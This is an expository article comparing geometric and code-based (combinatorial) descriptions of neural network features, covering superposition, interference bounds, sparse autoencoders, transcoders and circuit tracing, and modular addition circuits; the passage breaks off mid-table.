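# Geometric and code-based views of neural computation

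## Two descriptions of the same network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units called neurons. Their behaviour depends on numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task well. These numbers come with no explanation, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes and how. They have two ways of describing the inside of a network. In the geometric view, each property the network detects in its input corresponds to a direction in a space of possible internal states. In the code view, which Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) set out in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, each property corresponds to a set of neurons, which can be identified from the signs of the trained numbers.

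### Neurons, layers and features

A neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. In most of the work discussed here that function is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals as they are and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With inputs x1 to xn, the neuron computes

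ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + bias).

An input with a positive weight raises the neuron's total, one with a negative weight lowers it, and one with a weight of zero has no effect. A negative bias sets a threshold that the inputs must exceed before the neuron outputs anything. Weights and biases stay fixed once training ends, while the neuron's output, called its activation, changes with the input.

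Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The activations of one layer, written in a fixed order, form a vector. For example, three neurons with activations 1, 1 and 0 give the vector (1, 1, 0), which is also a point in three-dimensional space. A layer of a thousand neurons gives a point in a thousand dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "this text mentions a dog" or, in a network that has learned a logic problem, "x3 and x11 are both true". The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts every function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has discovered but people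 have not. They settled loosely on the third, which counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. The difficulty of defining a feature mostly disappears for logic problems, because the experimenter wrote the formula and knows its parts.

Neural networks would be easy to interpret if every feature had its own neuron. Some features do, and Elhage and colleagues cite neurons in an image-recognition network that detect curves. In language models such neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must share dimensions. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because a rotation alone can produce them, as Shi,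 Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents one feature along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, yet each neuron's activation changes with both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the features rather than the neurons. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder (a rule for reading feature values back from the activations) must still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

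### One small layer, twice

An example layer has four inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and three neurons, A, B and C. Its weights and biases are as follows.

| Neuron | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The layer has two features to compute, "x1 and x2 are both true" and "x3 and x4 are both true". Running it on a few inputs gives these activations.

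| True inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 and x4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| all four | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A geometric description starts from the second table. The feature "x1 and x2" has the direction (1, 1, 0), because the activation vector points that way when this feature is present and the other is absent. The feature "x3 and x4" has the direction (0, 1, 1). The two directions meet at an angle of 60 degrees. Multiplying the activation vector by (1, 1, 0), entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for testing whether "x1 and x2" holds on a given input. The score is 2 when x1 and x2 are true, and 1 when the true inputs are x3 and x4, or x1 and x3. That 1 is interference, a false signal that arises because directions overlap. A cut-off between 1 and 2 gives the right answer as long as no more than two inputs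 are true at once. If x1, x3 and x4 are all true, the score is also 2, and the cut-off gives the wrong answer.

The code description needs only the first table. Inputs x1 and x2 both have positive weights into neurons A and B, while x3 and x4 both have positive weights into B and C. The feature "x1 and x2" therefore has the code {A, B}, and the feature "x3 and x4" has the code {B, C}. Neuron B is polysemantic because it belongs to both codes. A and B are both active when x1 and x2 are true, but only B is active when x1 and x3 are true. If training had produced weights of 0.9 or 1.1 instead of the 1s, every vector in the second table would shift a little, but the codes would stay the same because they depend only on which weights are positive.

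In a layer this small, neuron A alone is enough to answer the first question, and with two features for three neurons there is no superposition. Sharing neurons begins to matter when there are more features. Four neurons form six pairs, so a four-neuron layer could give each of six features a code of two neurons. Each neuron would then belong to three codes, so no neuron alone would be enough to answer any of the questions.

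### What each view claims

Elhage and colleagues state the geometric claim about representation as two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe the activations using features that make sense independently of one another. Linearity means that each feature has a direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. This holds only roughly in the small layer. The directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) add up to (1, 2, 1), but with all four inputs true the layer produces (1, 3, 1), because neuron B subtracts its threshold once, not twice. Their claim about computation follows from how a layer works. With suitable weights, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, and its ReLU can then remove small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues also hypothesize that a trained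 network is in effect a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

Adler and colleagues make a similar claim about representation, that each feature has its own set of neurons and these sets may overlap a little. They add an account of computation, which they call feature channel coding. The network sends all the inputs to a feature to the same set of neurons, and each neuron in that set computes the feature, so the whole set becomes active when the feature is present. In the small layer, x1 and x2 both go to A and B, and each of these neurons becomes active when its inputs add up to more than its threshold.

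The code view also depends more heavily on the neurons being the right units, which they are not in some parts of a network. Word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words, have coordinates, but no ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could apply an invertible linear map to all these vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow, and the result would be an identical model whose coordinates mean something quite different. Each direction would map to a new direction, but a set of coordinates would have no such counterpart, so asking for a feature's code makes sense only where an activation function acts on each neuron separately.

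### Activations or weights

The two descriptions of the small layer drew on different evidence. Running the layer reveals the direction (0, 1, 1) only if the data include an input where x3 and x4 are both true. The weights show the direction regardless of the data, but they do not show how often x1 and x3 occur together in practice, so they do not show how much harm the overlap at neuron B does.

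In large networks, where nobody has a list of the features, researchers taking the geometric view usually record activations on many inputs and search them for directions. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Adler and colleagues say their method analyses the weight matrices directly, without examining activations or training a second network.

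That freedom requires the columns of the weight matrix to stand for known things. In the small layer they are x1 to x4. Deeper in a network, a layer's inputs are themselves activations in which earlier features are mixed together. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, imitate this by putting a mixing matrix in front of the layer. They find the codes by multiplying the layer's weights by that matrix, which they know because they built the network. For larger networks, they expect to need approximate dictionaries of features, or something like a sparse autoencoder.

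The choice of evidence doesn't always follow the choice of description either. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes networks in terms of directions, but argues that activations alone give only correlations, because they show the contexts in which a feature appears, not what it does there. It uses the weights to trace which components of the network each feature reads from and writes to. So whether to describe directions or sets of neurons is a separate question from whether to study activations or weights, even if most of the literature pairs directions with activations and sets of neurons with weights.

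### How the contrast arose

Researchers had studied overlapping directions and shared neurons for years before Adler and colleagues first presented them as rival descriptions in April 2025. They defined combinatorial interpretability as the analysis of patterns in the signs of a network's weights and biases (positive, negative or zero), and presented feature channel coding as a shift of focus from directionality to codes. In *Cracking the code*, an article written that month for Red Hat, the software company that employs two of them, they compared the shift to reading a circuit's wiring diagram instead of measuring its voltages. They said geometric work had identified some of the features that networks learn and roughly how networks represent them, but had not explained the step-by-step calculation that combines them.

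This is a fair description of where most of the effort had gone, but it is too strong as a claim about the whole geometric literature. Elhage and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that a small network could compute absolute values with its features in superposition.

Adler and colleagues also wrote that the two views are not mutually exclusive, and the small layer shows why. The cosine of the angle between its two directions is 1/2, and its two codes share one neuron out of two. Whenever all codes have the same size and every active neuron has the same activation, the cosine between two directions equals the fraction of neurons that their codes share, so two directions are nearly perpendicular exactly when their codes have few neurons in common. The two quantities match less closely when activations are unequal or some weights are negative, as they are in any trained network. Even so,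 the two views differ only slightly on how features are stored. The claims that could turn out to be wrong are those about computation, and the claim that signs alone are enough to read it.

A later version of the paper, *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, appears on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The entry does not specify whether it belongs to a workshop or the main programme. The abstract still defines the method by the signs of weights and biases and still claims complete interpretations of several small networks, but it no longer includes the sentence about a shift from directionality to codes, perhaps only to save space. The new title suggests a narrower scope, and later work is also limited in scope. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the framework as designed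 for two-layer networks. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas and call the extension to larger models a research programme.

### Other things called a code

A code here is the set of neurons in one layer that belongs to a particular feature, and has nothing to do with software. Bebchuk and Shavit use the word differently. Their "code" is the pattern of signs that a single neuron has towards the inputs of one feature. Their "feature-channel code" is the placement of such patterns across neurons, which is closer to the usage here. They also write about distances between codes and "feature-space geometry", so the geometric and code-based views share some vocabulary.

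Neuroscientists use "code" more loosely, for any way that the activity of nerve cells carries information about a stimulus. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe's examples of how neurons might represent coloured shapes, using codes that range from "local" to highly "distributed". Those codes describe activity, whereas the codes of Adler and colleagues are fixed in the weights and exist even without an input. Like their work, *The Sign Code* (2026) is about signs in artificial networks, but its signs are those of the neurons' outputs and change from one input to the next.

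The literature on sparse coding, an older body of work on describing data with few elements, uses "code" in yet another way. Shi and colleagues follow this usage when they call the assignment of features to directions "the code", which gives the word a geometric meaning. In coding theory, the mathematics of error-correcting messages, a code is a collection of binary strings chosen to differ from one another in many places, and the number of places where two strings differ can be converted exactly into an angle. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) turns each string of length d into a vector by writing +1/√d for every 0 and −1/√d for every 1. If two strings differ in Δ places, the cosine of the angle between their vectors is 1 − 2Δ/d. Strings of length 8 that differ in four places give perpendicular vectors, and those that differ in three give a cosine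 of 1/4. An engineer who wants many nearly perpendicular directions can therefore take them from a published code in which any two strings differ in about half their places.

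## Features as directions

The linearity that the geometric view assumes amounts to a simple equation. If feature i has the direction wᵢ and, on a given input, the value fᵢ (zero when the feature is absent), the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Researchers speak of the network writing each feature along its direction. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of h and wᵢ, the same calculation that gave the scores for the small layer. Putting the sum in place of h shows what such a score contains:

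wᵢ·h = (wᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

Here Σ sums over every feature j other than i. The first part is the signal, which equals fᵢ exactly when wᵢ has length 1. The second part is the interference. Each other feature contributes its value times the dot product of its direction with wᵢ, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a d-dimensional layer that represents more than d features must have some interference.

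*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three colours represented as directions in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). Each direction has length 1 and lies at 120 degrees to the other two, so any two have a dot product of −1/2.

| Colours present | Activation vector | Red score | Green score | Blue score |
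|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a ReLU follows the readout, the result for red alone is perfect. With red and green, the output contains the two correct colours, but at half their true strength. With all three, every output is zero, so white looks the same as black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a medium salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) also produce the same activation vector. If at most two colours are ever present together, the vector determines them uniquely and these confusions disappear. Superposition relies on this kind of sparsity, where only a few features are active on any one input.

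In this example all the interference is negative, so a ReLU removes it. Removing positive interference also requires a negative bias, which lowers every score slightly before the ReLU and so shrinks the true values too. It is often enough to know that a feature is present without its exact value, and a layer can fit many more features when this is the case.

### How small interference can be

When features outnumber dimensions, interference has an exact lower limit. Take F features in d dimensions and any linear readout that gives exactly 1 when its own feature is present alone with value 1. Square the interference for every ordered pair of features and take the average. This average is at least

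(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

The limit belongs to a family of bounds that go back to work by Lloyd Welch in 1974. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a short proof. It uses an F × F matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the score for feature i when only feature j is present. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to F. Because every score passes through d dimensions, the matrix has rank at most d. For any such matrix, the square of the diagonal sum is at most d times the sum of the squared entries, so the squared entries add up to at least F²/d. The diagonal contributes F, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least F²/d − F. Dividing by the number of these entries, F(F − 1), gives the formula.

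For the three colours, F is 3 and d is 2, so the floor is 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4. Every dot product between two colours has size 1/2, and its square is 1/4. The colours therefore reach the floor, and no other three directions in a plane have a lower average squared dot product.

When there are many more features than dimensions, the floor on mean squared interference is close to 1/d and hardly depends on the number of features. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference between two features can't be much smaller than 1/64, whether the layer represents forty thousand features or four million. The number of features active at once matters more. If 100 features are active and their contributions have random signs, the total interference is about 10/64, or 0.16. It would be far larger if the contributions all had the same sign.

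Each feature must read as 1 on its own. Otherwise, one could reduce interference tenfold just by multiplying the whole readout by a tenth, which would shrink the signal by the same factor.

### Toy models of superposition

The experiments that made this picture standard date from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such overlapping directions by itself. They made up a list of features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. It computed

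ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where x is the list of feature values and the columns of W are the directions. Multiplying by W writes the features, multiplying by its transpose Wᵀ takes all the dot products, and b is a bias. A version without the ReLU learned only as many features as it had dimensions, choosing the ones that counted most towards its error. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were often active. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them than it had dimensions.

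Overlaps between features cause little error when features are rare enough, because almost every input then contains at most one feature. When one feature is present, the ReLU removes negative interference without adding error, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference. Overlaps cause error only when several features occur together.

The directions also formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of the squared projections of all the directions onto it, including its own. For the three colours, this gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. When they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at particular values, including 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs of opposite directions, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons.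 They suspected that the pattern was "too elegant to be true" and partly an accident of the set-up, in which all features were independent, equally sparse and equally important.

Two other results from the same work have received less attention than the shapes. In one variant, the compressed layer had its own ReLU, so its individual neurons mattered. Many features then each had a dedicated neuron, and the others typically corresponded to sets of neurons. The best-known paper on directions therefore already described features in terms close to those of the code view.

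The other result was that the networks did not always avoid interference between features that tend to occur together. They kept such features perpendicular if there was room. If there wasn't, they placed them close together, so that each raised the other's score. With even less room, they merged them into a single direction.

### When interference helps

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose two features are always present together with equal values, and both have the one-number direction 1/√2. The score for each feature is half its own value plus interference equal to half the other's value, so the total is correct. If only one feature is present, both get a score of half that feature's value, so the scores don't indicate which one is present.

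*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many features. Suppose F features vary together so closely that d independent patterns account for all their variation. The best linear network with d dimensions can then reconstruct every feature exactly, even though the directions overlap. With values measured from their averages, the interference on feature i equals (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ, the part of the value that the signal leaves out. This is principal component analysis, an old statistical method that keeps the directions in which data vary most, described in the language of superposition.

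Overlaps that use correlations also need smaller weights. If a network treats interference as noise, its feature directions need lengths of about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about F. In the arrangement that uses correlations, they add up to only d. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large weights, therefore favours this arrangement.

To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each word was a feature with the value 0 or 1, and the network had the same form as the 2022 network. With 200 dimensions, the directions for related words, such as sports terms and proper names, formed clusters. The clusters weakened at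 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay.

The directions of the months formed a circle that matched their order in the calendar and their use in text, where January occurs more often near December and February than near August. Seasonal words lay near the months they go with. When "December" appeared in a text along with "Christmas", it raised the score for "Christmas" and improved the reconstruction. When all twelve months appeared, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so a text that only listed the months did not produce a false positive for "Christmas". A linear decoder trained separately recovered 98% of the variance in the month features, although no month's direction was perpendicular to the others.

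"Beatles" is a more extreme case. In real text, the network accounted for more than half of the variance in this word and in the surnames of the band's members. Reconstruction almost completely failed when each of these words appeared alone. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles". Related words raised the score, and a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false positives when those words appeared without "Beatles".

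This makes it harder to say what a direction represents. A score for "Beatles" that depends on the surrounding words is partly a guess from context, so the feature lacks the independence from other features that decomposability requires. Not every feature depends on context in this way. In the 800-dimensional network, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a moderate standard (half of the variance), while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

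The arrangement depends on the number of dimensions as well. Prieto and colleagues also built artificial data with twelve features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network's directions formed the same circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, as in 2022, and with twelve they were perpendicular.

Clusters and circles like these also appear in language models, and the older account of interference as noise did not explain them. The experiment shows that word statistics alone can produce such shapes, but it used only a one-layer model that compresses word lists, so it doesn't establish that the shapes in language models have the same origin. Some circles have a different origin, because networks that learn modular arithmetic use them to calculate.

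### Finding directions in a language model

In all these experiments the researchers knew the features in advance. In a language model they know neither the directions nor the values, so they use a sparse autoencoder to estimate both from recorded activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied one to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

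A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes a value for each entry in the dictionary as fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ), where x is the recorded activation vector and eᵢ is a learned direction for reading. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector as a constant plus f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, using a separate set of directions for writing. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

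|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|wᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ is a number that the researchers choose. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so most of the values end up at zero. Including the length |wᵢ| closes a loophole, since training could otherwise make the values tiny and the directions long without using any fewer features.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million entries, on activations from halfway through the model's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the entries were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Many of the rest were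 easy to interpret. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

To check such interpretations, the researchers first tested whether the concept was present whenever the feature was active. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well passages of text matched the proposed description. They then steered the model under study by setting a feature to a chosen value. Its outputs changed in ways that fitted the descriptions, including for features related to deception and sycophancy.

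Steering provides causal evidence, so it is stronger than any record of when a feature is active. It shows that later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits its label. But it doesn't show that the response comes from this feature alone. By the readout equation, adding c times wᵢ to the activations changes the score of every other feature j by c(wᵢ·wⱼ), so steering strongly along one direction also changes the scores of features with similar directions. Steering also doesn't show that the model uses the feature in the same way at the values that occur in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to test whether their features were faithful to the model's computation.

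A good score on standard evaluations doesn't prove that a sparse autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. Shi and colleagues' survey cites experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations, even though their directions could barely move from their random starting points. In the survey's ranking of claims about features, detecting a property in the activations ranks near the bottom, and claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour.

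### Linking features together

A dictionary for one layer lists features but doesn't show how the model computes them. Researchers study that computation with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but have a different target. A transcoder takes the input to one of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary neurons described earlier, and learns to predict the block's output using only a few active features. Because it maps input to output, it can replace the block.

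Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built on this in their 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, to replace all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model. They then chose a prompt and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others on the way to the output. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, would normally make these effects hard to separate, so they froze both the attention patterns and the activations' normalization factors at their values for that prompt. This makes all the effects between features linear, according to the summary *Paper of the Day*. In the simplest case, one feature's effect on another is the first feature's value times the dot product of the direction it writes along and the direction the second reads from. This product is a single term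 of the readout equation.

The software library *circuit-tracer* computes these direct effects for every active feature and every input token. It also includes error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Users can set a feature to another value and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind used Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, to publish replications and extensions of the work.

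### The objection from the code view

Adler and colleagues argue that circuits built with sparse autoencoders and transcoders are approximations for particular inputs. They say such circuits show which features influence others on one input, but not how the features depend on one another across all inputs, what function produces that dependence, or how the network computes it. They also object that a transcoder replaces part of the network with a newly trained part, so researchers study a reconfigured model.

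Suppose a transcoder for the small layer from the previous section has one unit that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and writes along (1, 1, 0), and another that computes ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1) and writes along (0, 1, 1).

| True inputs | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| x3 and x4 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| x1 and x3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| all four | (1, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |

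The best reply to the objection about inputs is that it applies to attribution graphs and not to transcoders as such. This transcoder's weights are the same for every input, and they show that its first feature depends only on x1 and x2. An attribution graph covers one prompt because it freezes that prompt's attention patterns. However, a large transcoder's weights are hard to interpret without any prompt, because overlapping directions create nonzero connections even between features that never occur together. Finding out which connections matter therefore requires data.

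The transcoder also specifies a function, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is a soft AND that anyone can read from the weights. The objection therefore applies to sparse autoencoders, which only describe the activations at one point, but it is too strong for transcoders. It still holds in part, because the function belongs to the transcoder and may differ from the one the original network computes. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the product x1·x2 agree whenever each input is 0 or 1, but when both inputs are 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.25. If the training data contain only zeros and ones, a transcoder could learn either function, regardless of which one the network computes. Interventions on the original model can expose such differences, at least for the values researchers try.

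Adler and colleagues have the stronger case on mechanism. The transcoder has one unit for "x1 and x2", while the layer computes this feature twice, in neurons A and B. When x1 and x3 are true, neuron B becomes active, but nothing happens in the transcoder. The transcoder therefore omits the interference that comes from sharing a neuron. An attribution graph would put this interference in an error node, so a researcher could see that something there affected the output but not that the cause was a shared neuron. The original method for building these graphs also took attention patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later narrowed this separate gap by explaining the patterns through interactions between features and adding this information to the graphs.

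Adler and colleagues call the circuits these tools extract highly valuable for understanding and debugging models, and they describe their own approach as being at a much earlier stage. They explain the tools' success by proposing that each layer first separates the mixed activations it receives into individual features and then sends these to the neurons that use them. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders approximate the first of these steps. The disagreement is over how complete an explanation has to be, and the complete explanations that Adler and colleagues offer are for small networks.

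### Trained directions compared with random ones

If a trained dictionary came very close to the interference floor, one might conclude that training had found an efficient arrangement of directions. Borobia and colleagues tested this reasoning on 40 published matrices, 24 of them sparse autoencoder decoders. The other 16 were matrices of outgoing MLP weights from a language model that mixes convolution with attention, and in these each "feature" is a single neuron. The layers had 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85 times as many directions.

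For each matrix they computed the smallest average squared interference that any linear readout could achieve, and divided it by the floor. The calculation uses each direction's leverage, which measures how far it stands apart from all the others. Leverage is 1 for a direction perpendicular to the rest and close to 0 for one that the rest nearly duplicate. If a feature has leverage ℓ, the squared interference on its best readout adds up to 1/ℓ − 1. The leverages always add up to d, and the average interference reaches the floor exactly when they are all equal to d/F. Each of the three colours has leverage 2/3, so its squared interference adds up to 1/2, or 1/4 from each of the other two colours.

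| Directions | Interference relative to the floor |
|---|---|
| Random, in seven matching shapes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| 40 published matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| Autoencoders fitted to a randomly initialized model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |

Random directions come very close to the floor, because random sampling spreads leverage very evenly in high dimensions. All 40 trained matrices have a higher ratio than random directions of the same shape. The highest ratio, from layer 17 of the language model Qwen3-8B, means that typical interference is only about 10% above the minimum, after taking the square root. The choice of layer affected the ratio much more than the width of the dictionary did. In a series of dictionaries for one layer of another model, the ratio was 1.067 for the narrowest and 1.073 for the widest, which was sixteen times wider.

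Most of the excess over the floor seems to come from what the model learned, rather than from fitting a sparse autoencoder. The last row of the table supports this. EleutherAI, a research group, trained autoencoders with the same recipe on ten layers of the small language model SmolLM2-135M and on a copy whose weights were still random. The autoencoders for the random copy had ratios close to the floor, and in all ten layers the one for the trained model had the higher ratio. This is good evidence, but it comes from a single pair of models. Dead entries are another complication, because they count towards the ratio even though they never affect the autoencoder's output.

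These results undermine closeness to the floor as evidence of efficient design, because random directions get closer than a ratio of 1.01 without any training. Borobia and colleagues also construct a useless set of directions that reaches the floor exactly. In two dimensions, features 1 and 3 get the direction (1, 0), and features 2 and 4 get (0, 1). The floor for four features in two dimensions is 1/3. Each feature has interference 1 with its duplicate and 0 with the other two, so the average squared interference is also 1/3. But no readout could tell feature 1 from feature 3. At a minimum, a claim of efficient geometry needs a comparison with the same number of random directions in the same number of dimensions.

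A distance from the floor isn't evidence of bad design either. Borobia and colleagues did find a second way in which the trained matrices were worse than random ones. Once enough features are active at the same time, there is at least one feature that no readout using a weighted sum and a cut-off can always detect correctly. All the published matrices reached this point with between 4 and 40 fewer active features than random ones. But this result describes the worst feature in the worst combination, and the researchers did not test whether it affects reconstruction or steering in practice.

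The floor also gives all pairs of features equal weight, whether or not they occur together, and treats all interference as harmful. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, this would include the overlap between "December" and "Christmas", even though that overlap improved the reconstruction. Clusters of related features could also explain why leverage is uneven in trained models, since directions in a crowded cluster have less leverage than isolated ones. Borobia and colleagues did not test that explanation, which would require data on which features occur together as well as the decoder matrices.

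## Geometry that computes: circles, rotations and curves

Adler and colleagues object that geometry has explained storage but not computation. The best test of this objection is a calculation that seems to depend partly on how the activation vectors are arranged. Researchers have studied several, including addition on a circle, ordinary addition in language models, and counting the characters in a line of text.

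### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps round. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. Each number n can be placed on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of 30n°, at the point (cos 30n°, sin 30n°). Adding numbers then means adding their angles. Nine is at 270° and five is at 150°, so their sum is at 420°. That is a full turn plus 60°, which is the angle for two.

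A network works with the coordinates of these points, not with the angles. Two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Nine has the coordinates (0, −1) and five has (−√3/2, 1/2). The identities give (1/2, √3/2), the point at 60°.

To read off the answer, one takes the dot product of this point with the point of every possible answer. For an answer at angle γ the score is

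cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ = cos(α + β − γ),

which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all others. Here two scores 1, one and three score 0.87, and eight, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The high scores of the neighbours do no harm, because only the highest score counts.

The readout is linear because the points of the possible answers are fixed. Rotating by a fixed angle is also linear, so a weight matrix could add five to any number. But adding b when b is itself an input requires a nonlinear operation, because the angle-addition identities multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, and a weighted sum cannot multiply two inputs.

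### A network that learned the clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to add numbers modulo 113. The network had attention followed by an MLP with 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It first memorized those pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

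The trained network placed the numbers around five circles, with a different angle between consecutive numbers on each. At frequency k, the number n has the angle 360kn/113 degrees, and the frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single circle at frequency 1 would make neighbouring answers almost tie, because an answer off by one would score 0.998 and the correct answer would score 1. The same wrong answer scores about −0.39 when averaged over the five frequencies with equal weight.

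The evidence for the readout is strong. The combined weights from neurons to answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed these directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. When they removed everything else, its loss (the error that training minimizes) fell by half.

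The multiplication is harder to explain. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial containing products of sines and cosines at a single frequency matched the activations well, and replacing the activations with the polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. But a ReLU doesn't multiply, and the polynomials describe the neurons' outputs without explaining how weighted sums followed by ReLUs produce them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) say in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this work still treated the MLP as a black box.

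### How neurons double an angle

Yip and colleagues analysed the inner workings of a variant of the network whose attention is constant, so that it only averages the two input points. Earlier researchers had named this variant's method "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method above. The MLP only has to double the angle of the midpoint. For example, the midpoint between nine (270°) and five (150°) lies at 210°, at a distance of 1/2 from the centre, and doubling 210° gives 420°, which is again 60°.

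Each neuron has a preferred angle φ, called its phase. If the midpoint has angle θ and distance r from the centre, the neuron computes ReLU(r cos(θ − φ)) and writes the result along the direction at angle 2φ. For example, with eight neurons whose phases are 45° apart, the midpoint of nine and five activates four of them.

| Phase of neuron | Activation | Direction it writes along |
|---|---|---|
| 135° | 0.13 | (0, −1) |
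| 180° | 0.43 | (1, 0) |
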